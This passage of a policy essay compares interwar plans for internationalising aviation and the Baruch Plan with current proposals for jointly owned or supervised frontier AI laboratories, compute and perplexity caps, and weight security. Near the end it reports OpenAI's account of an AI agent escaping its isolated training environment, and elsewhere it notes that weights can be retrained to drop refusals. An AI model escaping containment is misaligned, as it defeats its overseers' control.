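| Britain | Ministers thought ownership impracticable | In favor by 1946, if others agreed |
| France | Main sponsor, then gave way | In favor |
| United States | Rejected control outside Europe | Rejected any body with binding powers |
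| Soviet Union | Took part | Stayed away |
| Aircraft covered | Those above a disputed weight | Those on international trunk routes |

Germany's demand for equality and Britain's opposition in principle were no longer obstacles. The argument about unladen weight had also ended, because the Australians and New Zealanders defined the international fleet by its routes. The plan still failed, mainly because the country with the largest airlines would not accept an authority over them. This supports the view that national interest in aviation, more than the German question, defeated the airline plan in 1933.

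The security argument for international airlines was weaker at Chicago than it had been at Geneva, where governments were discussing the abolition of bombers. The plan defined the fleet by its routes and left every domestic airliner in national hands, including the huge American fleet, so it would have done little to stop states from converting airliners into bombers. States also intended to keep their air forces, and by 1944 a heavy bomber was a far better weapon than any converted airliner. The commercial stakes were much higher than they had been at Geneva.

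The Soviet absence still mattered after the conference. The founders left one of the 21 seats on the provisional organization's council empty in the hope that the Soviet Union would join. At Montreal, the United States, Canada and the South American republics wanted to fill the seat, while Britain, Australia, New Zealand and most European countries wanted to keep it open. The assembly voted 20 to 18 to fill it, and elected Ireland.

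### Article 45

The campaigners for an international air force came closer to success than those for international airlines. Article 45 of the United Nations Charter of 1945 requires members to keep national air force contingents immediately available for joint enforcement action. Zaidi (2021), in *Technological Internationalism*, treats the article as a descendant of the interwar proposals. The article most resembles the mildest of these proposals, Lord Robert Cecil's 1922 plan for earmarked national aircraft. The Charter does not provide for a single corps like the one Noel Baker proposed, or for an international bomber force like the one proposed for the League.

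Even this modest arrangement depended on later agreements between the Security Council and the member states about the size and readiness of the contingents. Each of the five permanent members could veto these agreements. In 1947 the five members' military advisers reported that they had failed to agree on the basic terms. The Soviet Union wanted all five to provide forces of the same size and composition, while the others would have let each provide more of the kinds of forces in which it was strongest. No state ever concluded an agreement, and the UN never had an air force.

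The veto removed some of Spaight's objection because it prevented the force from being used against a great power. But only a great power could have delivered the knock-out blow, so the force would have been useless against that threat.

### The Baruch Plan

Zaidi describes how internationalists turned from aviation to atomic energy after Hiroshima. Atomic energy posed a more severe form of the convertibility problem, because the plants that make fuel for power stations can also make the explosive for bombs. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the American government that inspectors could not police national atomic industries. It recommended an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium supplies and own or manage every dangerous plant. States and companies could carry on the safer activities under license. France had reasoned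 the same way about airliners above a weight limit.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added that violations of the authority's rules should be punished without fail, and that no state should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the system of control was working.

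Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and then discuss control. The Soviet government also refused to give up the veto. At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions were enough to defeat the plan, because it needed Soviet participation and the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

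The leading power in aviation had refused to share control, but in atomic energy the United States led and offered to share, and the Soviet Union refused. A leader's unwillingness to share therefore cannot explain every failure. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, and to trust an authority in which American allies held most of the votes. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its weapons before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. France and Germany had been stuck at Geneva on a similar question of which step should come first. The delay in 1946 also favored the Soviet Union, which kept working on its bomb during the negotiations and tested one in August 1949.

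## Current plans for an internationally owned AI project

International ownership is again being proposed, this time for artificial intelligence, and European countries have agreed to set up a small joint laboratory. The plans concern frontier models, which are AI systems at or near the state of the art in key capabilities. Training compute is the total calculation used to produce a model. Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

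Some plans would create a multinational frontier laboratory, a developer that several states own or govern, to compete with private companies. Others would give such a laboratory a monopoly and forbid anyone else to train models as powerful as its own. Supervision plans would leave AI developers under their current owners.

### A monopoly with a ban elsewhere

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made the best-known monopoly proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual work that people can. MAGIC would bring leading experts together in a single secure facility, and a global moratorium would ban training models above a set amount of compute anywhere else, including in private laboratories.

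A related policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), proposes closing MAGIC's buildings to outsiders, isolating its network, and requiring staff to have security clearances. MAGIC would study how to control very capable systems and distribute the benefits of safe ones around the world. Because it would have no rivals, it could take as long as it needed to do this.

The moratorium would work only if governments knew who had the chips. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that most companies anywhere could buy advanced AI chips and that nobody was tracking them. They wanted members to monitor this hardware and suggested that developers disclose large training runs for an international body to audit. This is a reasonable approach for very large data centers, which are hard to hide, but a weaker one for chips that companies have already bought. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance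 from less compute, so members would have to keep lowering the compute threshold.

The other main objection is that whoever controlled MAGIC would control the world's most powerful technology. *Taking control* promises "democratic oversight", but a global body would include governments that are not democratic. If the United Nations ran MAGIC, the Security Council could deadlock. But a global project would have more legitimacy than one limited to allies, and a better chance of including China.

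### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has designed a monopoly, modeled on Intelsat, that the United States might accept. Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites, and it became a private company in 2001. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that this precedent fits better than CERN, the European physics laboratory, or the Manhattan Project, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than science or war. A later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty.

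The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder, because Forethought wants to keep open the chance that China will join.

Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, and 23 percent would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or choosing which values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

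This limit on American power is weaker than it looks, because companies could buy shares but could not vote. If they bought the full 23 percent and only the other 77 percent voted, the United States would have 67.5 percent of the vote, just over two-thirds. The same could happen at the start, before anyone had bought those shares. Requiring the agreement of five other founders would still limit the United States, but the draft treaty leaves out that requirement. Forethought presumably did not intend this, since it describes the American share as 52 percent of votes, and a better draft could fix it.

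Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. To stop the American government from seizing the project, leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible". Splitting the weights would protect stored copies better than models in use, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half of those computers would be in the United States.

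The project would hire one or more private companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, as contractors and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It would own the resulting models. Members would need its approval to train any other model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to be able to verify that the model could not automate much of AI research.

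Members would share profits in proportion to their investment. Non-members that respected the training limit would get some equity, cheap but restricted access to models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

One objection is that the United States already leads in AI and has no need to share control of it. Forethought replies that partners could share the cost, supply researchers and guarantee access to chips and chip-making machines. They could also threaten to withhold those machines or start their own project. These arguments would be most persuasive if American leaders expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly. But Forethought thinks they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, which makes an agreement less likely.

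Larger training runs would also bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts this, despite the plan's focus on safety, because a project far ahead of its rivals could pause at dangerous moments without being overtaken. This argument requires the project to have such a lead. If China stayed outside and kept up, the project would have accelerated a race, and Forethought lists racing or conflict with China as a risk. It also worries about bureaucracy, theft of secrets and concentration of power.

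The treaty would be temporary, with a permanent settlement due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. By then, the smaller founders would have much less to bargain with than at the start, when the United States still needed their chip-making equipment. Forethought only tentatively favors an international project. The note is labelled as work in progress, from a line of research its author does not currently plan to continue.

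### Joint laboratories that compete with companies

Most of the plans that governments have discussed would not ban anyone's AI. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to propose a research council that would pool Europe's resources as CERN does (The Next Web, 2024). *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains a detailed design for such an institution.

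*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. It argues that these countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese systems, which the owners could restrict or exploit, or avoid those systems and fall behind.

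*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes what a serious attempt would require, although Leicht does not expect one to happen. He wrote it in June 2026, just after the American government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. The government was worried about cybersecurity at home, and its allies lost access as a side effect.

| | CERN for AI | Bridge-power partnership | Moonshot |
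|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and associated European states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | AI powers other than the United States and China | EU, Canada, Australia; Britain, Japan and South Korea invited |
| Owner | An EU public-private body under government control | Member states; legal form open | Governments at first, partly private later |
| Votes | Partly weighted by investment; supermajority for major decisions | No rule; appointed managers run operations | Full members only; no rule |
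| Site | A central research hub and separate computing hubs | A few core facilities, with computing in several countries | Offices in several cities, data centers in several countries |
| Private laboratories | Can fund programs and license models | Can license data to it and build on its models | It buys out firms such as Mistral and Cohere |
| Security of weights | Stricter tier for sensitive models; licenses for qualified firms | Prefers data centers that members host and own | Secure data centers, with help from national security agencies |
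| Benefits | Open releases, licenses, possible profit sharing | Guaranteed access; licenses equal or scaled to contribution | Access and equity for members; access for outside funders |

The European design has the most detailed constitution. Each member government would have one representative on a board that appoints the director and approves major releases, and the European Commission might have a tie-breaking seat. Companies could advise but not govern. The board would stay out of daily management, because governments might otherwise steer money to their own industries. Partial members would pay less and could not see the most sensitive work. If a country leaked technology, the board could suspend its votes or expel it.

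Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory to license most of its models to other firms rather than sell them itself. The laboratory would keep the weights of any model with extreme security risks and run it for customers. This is sensible, but the laboratory would then need a commercial product team just when its work became most dangerous.

Some Europeans doubt that Europe needs a new institution. Kimmo Koski, who directs a Finnish computing center, told Research Professional News (*Cern for AI seen as a positive step*, 2025) that the EU should make better use of EuroHPC, its existing supercomputing partnership, "instead of reinventing the wheel". Petropoulos and colleagues reply that existing programs are too small and scattered for frontier work and have no research strategy of their own.

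Petropoulos and colleagues would nevertheless give the laboratory the same legal form as EuroHPC, partly because EuroHPC started work only ten months after the Commission proposed it. In 2023, however, EuroHPC could recruit only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36, which it blamed on its small administration and the shortage of specialists. They think a new body could avoid this problem by setting its own salaries and dropping the nationality rules that EuroHPC imposed on itself. Both changes are legally possible, but member governments would have to accept paying foreign researchers far more than their own officials.

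#### Cost

The designs differ most on cost. *Building CERN for AI* budgets €30 to €35 billion for the first three years, about €25 billion of it for data centers. Abecassis and colleagues project that a single leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028, so the European budget would buy one cluster with money left over. They warn that such projections are unreliable and cite other forecasts that are several times higher.

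Leicht puts the total at $500 billion over four years:

- $275 to $300 billion for about three million advanced chips and the data centers to house them
- $65 billion for staff, including packages of hundreds of millions of dollars for each of about seven founders
- $80 billion to keep voters and industries on side, in what he calls "effectively a package of bribes"
- $25 billion to buy out existing AI companies
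- $25 billion to rent or take over computing power until the new data centers open
- about $16 billion for energy, grid improvements and access to foreign AI agents

Leicht admits that he is not an expert on data centers and claims only that his figure is the right order of magnitude. It is still more useful than the European figure for judging whether a laboratory could stay at the frontier, because it includes the experiments and AI coding agents that developers need between final training runs. The optimists' best reply is that a laboratory can succeed with less money. Abecassis and colleagues point out that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht answers that the low figures people quote for Chinese models cover only the final training run.

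#### Talent and chips

Abecassis and colleagues also argue that bridge powers could attract the necessary researchers, since 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure includes everyone from those countries who now works for an American company, so it is a better measure of where researchers come from than of their willingness to move. Older papers have also had more time to collect citations, whereas a laboratory would need people who have recently trained large models. Leicht proposes recruiting these people directly from American laboratories, whose methods they would bring with them.

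Chips are a harder problem, because all three laboratories would depend on American designs and the American government could block the sale. Abecassis and colleagues concede in a note that their plan assumes continued access. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would threaten to withhold the machines and materials that American chip companies need. He expects Nvidia, the main chip designer, to lobby for the project to protect its supplies. But he calls this a "highly risky bet". The United States could retaliate over trade or defense, or offer individual members a better deal to leave.

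#### Whether second place is worth having

Abecassis and colleagues say the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because even a partnership that never reached the frontier would train researchers, collect data and strengthen its members' negotiating position. Leicht disagrees, arguing that if the United States keeps its best models to itself, a second-rate laboratory will not give its owners what they lack, and if the United States continues to sell them, its allies can buy them.

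Leicht's argument is strong if the aim is military or strategic independence. It is weaker if the United States restricts access only occasionally, because a model some months behind the frontier could keep hospitals and ministries running during a cut-off. He accepts that such laboratories have some uses and would like private companies to build them. A government also gains less by paying for its own laboratory when free published models are closer to the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues write in one passage that published models lag by more than six months, and in another that they lag by only three months in some capabilities.

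A campaign for an "Airbus for AI", named after the European aircraft manufacturer, proposes that the joint laboratory publish its models. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) describes a public-private laboratory that trains general models and gives them away for national laboratories, universities and firms to build on. Public AI (2025), the group behind the campaign, calls it a laboratory "for the rest of the world". Publishing the models would share benefits more widely than any other design and leave no secret weights to steal, but nobody could withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose publishing the most capable models, so an open laboratory might have to stop short of the frontier or give up open publication, its main principle.

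### Supervision without joint ownership

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization, partly on the model of ICAO. It would certify countries whose regulation of AI met international standards, but would not own or inspect laboratories. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

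Governments could agree to this more easily than to joint ownership, since no company would have new owners and no government would have to spend billions. The trade penalties would also give countries a reason to join, but they would work much better against small countries than large ones. If American regulation failed an audit, a government that depends on American software could not easily stop importing it.

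*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a milder arrangement in which international monitors would assess the capabilities and possible misuse of high-risk models, and governments would report problems across borders. Its examples are the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies how states use nuclear material, and the convention that obliges states to give early warning of a nuclear accident. Early warning requires less trust than inspection because a government reports on itself, but the government can fail to report.

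Supervisors would need access to models that companies have not released. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) points out that these are often the most capable models, and urges Canada and the EU to demand visibility together. Even with full access, supervision would leave the profits and the final decisions with the companies and their home governments, so it would offer little to people who want joint ownership because they fear dependence on the United States. Supervision suits people who worry mainly about accidents and misuse, provided the leading countries let the inspectors in.

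### Money and governments in late 2026

European countries have agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab to work on frontier models and reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The public-private venture will have initial funding of over €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027. This is the closest governments have come to creating the competing laboratories in these plans.

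The initial funding is very small for that purpose, about a thirtieth of the amount proposed in *Building CERN for AI* and less than a four-hundredth of Leicht's estimate. Abecassis and colleagues project that one leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027, more than twice the laboratory's initial funding. The laboratory could do useful research on that budget, but it will need far more to train models that compete with the best American ones.

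The EU has announced much larger sums for AI in general:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | €20 billion from the EU, within a €200 billion total | The InvestAI investment partnership |
| July 2026 | €10 billion in public money, with a further €20 billion hoped for from investors | Seven "gigafactories", or very large AI data centers |
| 13 November 2026 | €500 billion, an estimate of what Europe needs | Computing power and European frontier models |
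| 25 November 2026 | €50 billion, planned | AI and quantum computing |

These amounts overlap, though the announcements do not make clear how, and little of the money is for a jointly owned developer. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the money for the gigafactories will go to firms that bid to build them. Each will have at least 100,000 advanced chips, so the seven together might have about a quarter of the number in Leicht's plan. Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five of them by 2027, but the EU only invited bids in July 2026.

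Von der Leyen gave the €500 billion estimate after a summit in Dublin. She expects the money to come from private investors and the next long-term EU budget, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). The Commission's figure is now close to Leicht's, but member states have not agreed to pay it. CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) reported a firmer plan twelve days later, but it is a tenth of the size and also covers quantum computing.

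Some of the longest-standing supporters of a "CERN for AI" accuse the Commission of borrowing the name. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who help lead a European network of AI laboratories, wrote in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* that its initiatives fall far short of the CERN for AI that scientists have sought for nearly ten years. Il Sole 24 Ore, reporting on a similar appeal from Bologna, found that earlier attempts had lacked a central headquarters, a shared budget and unified governance. The new laboratory will have at least some shared funding. The Commission is interested in restraint as well as competition, since von der Leyen called in September for pacing the development of frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

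Nearly every design includes Canada as a member or likely member, but Canada's own policy is less definite. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) describes a preference for national computing capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues. A joint laboratory could be one of those coalitions, though it would compete with national projects for money. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (9 November 2026) affirmed a "common responsibility" for building advanced AI that is safe and widely available. Governments could accept that language whether they wanted a shared laboratory or separate national ones.

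The United States has moved toward national control. The shutdown of Fable 5 showed that its government could withdraw a leading model worldwide without consulting anyone. According to Bello, the government pressed other countries in the autumn to call AI "super intelligence", the term used in an executive order of 29 September. Neither action suggests that it is preparing to give eight allies a veto over its best models, as Forethought's plan would require.

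In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) treats as an emerging part of global AI governance. The proposal concerns cooperation and common rules, so it is closer to supervision than to joint ownership. China would have no founding role in Forethought's project and no place in the bridge-power partnership. Only a global plan like MAGIC would need China's consent from the start.

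## How far the comparison with AI holds

Scholars who want a precedent for international control of AI usually choose atomic energy. In *International control of powerful technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) drew lessons from the years 1944 to 1951, when governments debated the Baruch Plan. They found that radical schemes of control can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". They also concluded that secrecy may do harm, that the public may favor cooperation but is easy to manipulate, and that technical experts need political skill. They expect governments to muddle through more often than to follow a clear strategy.

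Aviation gets much less attention. Zaidi's book on aviation and atomic energy mentions AI in a single sentence on its last page, as Chesterman (2026) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of that book and two others. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, thinks the outlook Zaidi described survives in proposals to put AI under a body of global experts. But he thinks the nuclear comparison has obvious limits. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials that only some countries have, and atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while he expects AI weapons to be neither expensive nor difficult to hide.

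The finding about cynical support also fits Geneva, where one drafter of the French plan privately called it "real as a tactic". This parallel and the others below between the Geneva proposals and AI are inferences from the documents unless credited to a scholar.

### A limit that inspectors can measure

France sorted aircraft by empty weight, which an inspector could check with a scale. Most AI plans use training compute for a similar reason, since the largest training runs need data centers that are hard to hide. But neither weight nor compute directly measures the dangerous ability. Britain's airliner type O was lighter and less powerful than type J, yet it could lift 540 kg more. The research group Epoch AI similarly points out that some training methods add much more capability than others for the same amount of compute.

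Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that AI advances mainly through larger pretraining runs, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He thought pretraining might be reaching its limits and that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Pretraining has since improved rapidly again, so he was wrong if he expected a lasting stall, but developers did have another way to make models more capable, as he said.

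In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested comparing models by a different yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the tokens (small units of text) that actually come next, its loss is −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would bar developers from going below a set value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

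Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it measures a result of training. Developers keep learning to get more from the same number of chips, and a perplexity limit would take those gains into account, unlike a compute limit. But perplexity has its own version of the type O problem. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of the progress between those two models.

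Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of those models (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies' unpublished models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap had pushed companies toward other methods.

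Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected on similar grounds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found it inadequate as the basis for a limit because it does not register reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies under a cap would have reason to rely more on that stage, which has alignment problems of its own. A limit on empty weight alone would have given aircraft designers the same kind of incentive, which is why many delegations at Geneva wanted to limit horsepower and wing area too. Pachocki likewise wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

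Companies could also manipulate the figure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model trained never to output the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to a letter that real text contains, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit, however capable it was. Auditors would easily notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, and they would need to read the company's algorithms and training data. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. There was a similar argument at Geneva over the definition of horsepower. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily with a shared set of test data, and they favor the limit despite its faults.

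On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, endorsed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They gave no figure for the first limit, named no one to check compliance, and set no penalty (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). France had also left the weight limits in its plan blank, although those limits determined how much of each country's fleet the plan would take. OpenAI did offer a principle for choosing the figure, that people must still be able to monitor what models do, whereas France only referred the question to experts.

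An inspector could measure an aircraft's empty weight without its designer's help, whereas measuring perplexity requires access to the model inside the company. Perplexity could therefore help developers who have already agreed to cooperate, but finding an uncooperative one would still depend on watching chips and data centers. Even that is difficult, because the more than 60 largest AI data centers, including some still under construction, have capacity equal to only about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

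A cap would also leave companies free to keep discovering better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an "overhang." A company that broke the limit could use it to catch up very quickly, and others could steal the methods. The French plan had a comparable weakness because it left aircraft factories under national control. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on pretraining methods. Many delegations at Geneva, by contrast, opposed limits on engines and wings partly because such limits might slow aircraft design.

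### Turning a civil product into a weapon

An airliner needed bomb racks and a bombsight to be much use as a bomber, and the most effective conversions took factories months or years. A capable AI model needs no such changes. A model that can find software flaws for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to comply.

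Groves argued that airlines and bomber squadrons wanted the same qualities in an aircraft. His argument fits AI better than aviation. Lorica notes that lower pretraining loss has come with better reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, so a company that wants only a better product also gets a better weapon. Airlines, by contrast, had no commercial use for guns or for a structure strong enough for combat.

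The British draft of 1933 would be a poor guide to supervising AI. It banned design features that made it easier to install military fittings, but a general-purpose AI model has no separate fittings to ban. Supervisors would have to find out who was using a model and for what. This would be like having the League's inspectors follow every flight instead of examining aircraft on the ground. International ownership would make supervision easier, since the owner would run the model and could see how people used it.

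The delegates also misjudged which military use would matter most. They worried about airliners as bombers, but the Ju 52 was most important in Spain as a troop transport. The founders of an AI laboratory could make the same mistake by writing its rules around one feared use, such as cyberattacks. Rules on who may use the strongest models at all would probably remain more effective after such an error than a list of forbidden uses.

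### Seizure by the host state

Under the French plan, an aggressor would have had whatever international airliners were on its soil when war began. Germany, France and Italy did not describe their fleets to the League, so the distances their airlines flew allow only a rough estimate of the number. In 1931 German airlines flew 10.4 million km, or 45 percent of the total of about 23.0 million for Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Including smaller countries would reduce that share. All of Europe's subsidized airlines together flew less than half the American total of 77.0 million km, or less than 38.5 million, so Germany's share of the European total was at least 27 percent.

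This estimate combines figures from 1931 and 1932 and assumes that an international service would have kept its aircraft where the traffic was. It probably overstates Germany's share of heavy aircraft, because the average German airliner had about half the capacity of the average British one.

AI computing power is much more concentrated. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reported Epoch AI's estimate that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's frontier computing capacity at the end of 2025. The United States acquired 78 percent of the new capacity in the first half of 2026. China has about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. These shares are only a rough guide to where the machines are, because American companies also run data centers abroad.

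| What the host seizes | Host's share | Left to everyone else for each unit seized |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: European airliners, low estimate | 27% | 2.7 |
| Germany: European airliners, high estimate | 45% | 1.2 |
| United States: the American half of Forethought's project | 50% | 1.0 |
| United States: all frontier computing capacity | 75% | 0.33 |

The other European states together would still have had more airliners than Germany after a seizure by Germany, whereas the rest of the world would have a third as much computing power as the United States after a seizure by the United States.

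Forethought wants to reduce this risk by putting half of its project's computing power outside the United States, but most current capacity is American, which makes that hard on a large scale. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power, with 75 in the United States, 10 in China and 15 elsewhere. If China did not join, the project could use at most 15 units abroad and therefore 15 in the United States. That would leave 60 American units outside the project, twice the project's capacity. A government that seized the weights could run the model on those units even if its allies switched off the project's machines. Building more data centers abroad would help, but the American share of new capacity has been growing.

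Physical location mattered more for aircraft, because an airliner could be in only one place. If Germany had seized 40 percent of the fleet, the League would have kept the other 60 percent. A model's weights can be copied, so a thief could get the whole model from any one site, and the owner would still have it. Theft is therefore more dangerous, but a host state cannot deprive its partners of a model if they already hold copies and have enough chips to run it. The partners in an AI project would have to choose between keeping full copies in several countries, which protects them against the host, and keeping as few as possible, which protects them against thieves. Forethought's idea of giving each founder part of an encrypted copy is meant to provide both kinds of protection.

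At least one AI company has already delayed a model partly to protect it from theft. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. An international laboratory with sites in several countries would have more places to guard against theft.

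### Powers that stay outside

In April 1933 four non-European governments, including the United States and Japan, refused international control outside Europe. Europeans could have tolerated the American refusal, because no airliner of the time could carry a useful load of bombs across the Atlantic. Chesterman recounts that The Economist considered the case for internationalization "overwhelming" in the 1930s because flying was by its nature supranational. But aircraft had short ranges, so the danger was regional, and a union of European states could have dealt with much of it.

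Distance gives no such protection against AI. An attacker can use a model against computers on another continent, and a company can sell access to it anywhere. A joint laboratory limited to Europe might reduce its members' dependence on foreign suppliers, but it could not protect them from a dangerous American or Chinese model the way a European airline union might have protected France from German airliners.

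Governments can slow down outsiders more easily in AI than they could in aviation. Many countries built airplanes in 1932, and Britain sold Germany 80 powerful engines despite a French warning. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the final stage of assembly, which makes it possible to track and restrict them. China reportedly has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but a smaller share of their total computing power, partly because of export controls.

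Some chips get past the controls, though. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The discrepancy does not prove smuggling, and $3 billion of chips would not close China's gap with the United States. But smuggling on that scale could supply a serious project outside a treaty, so a laboratory with a legal monopoly would still have to plan for illegal rivals.

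Most countries are outsiders in a different sense, because they are absent from the main international efforts to govern AI. Chesterman cites a United Nations study of prominent efforts, which found that seven rich countries took part in all of them and more than a hundred in none. Small states at Geneva at least had seats on the General Commission, and Denmark and Spain made proposals that went further than those of most great powers.

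### Sharing orders and benefits

France promised each country's aircraft factories an "equitable" share of orders. The promise was politically useful because airlines lost money and members would mainly have been sharing costs. A successful AI laboratory could offer profits and access to its models. These benefits attract different supporters. Factory orders would have pleased manufacturers and their workers, while access to a model could help hospitals or schools in a country with no AI industry. Chesterman notes that many people in developing countries worry more about missing out on the benefits of AI than about its misuse.

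A promise of access is also easier to break. If a Union had stopped buying from French factories, France would still have had the factories, but a country that uses a model on foreign computers can lose access to it overnight. America's allies learned this in 2026, when the US government shut down Fable 5.

Members who fear being cut off will want data centers and research teams of their own. The French plan had a related difficulty, because spreading the orders would have kept large-aircraft factories working in every industrial country. Spreading an AI project's sites and staff would likewise make each member more able to leave and build a rival. This may be acceptable, since members who cannot leave have little protection against a dominant partner, but it weakens any plan that depends on having only one laboratory.

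### Guarantees before surrender

France wanted guarantees of help before it gave up weapons, and Britain would not provide them. Many countries would not face this choice with AI, because they have no frontier developer to give up. The choice would be hardest for the United States and China. If either stopped its own companies from training the strongest models, it would want assurance that the other had stopped too and that the joint project would not be used as a weapon against it.

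Companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. According to Constantin, they say an AI agent got out of the isolated environment in which OpenAI was training it, and that the company responded in September by pausing work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has also decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

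These pauses show that AI developers will take small steps without a guarantee. They are much weaker evidence that a government would give up its main source of power. Claims of unilateral restraint also need checking. British ministers told the public that Britain had already disarmed, a claim that a later historian called "clearly untenable". An outside auditor could quickly confirm a company's pause from its computing records, but the draft treaties at Geneva offered no similarly quick way to test a claim about an entire air force.

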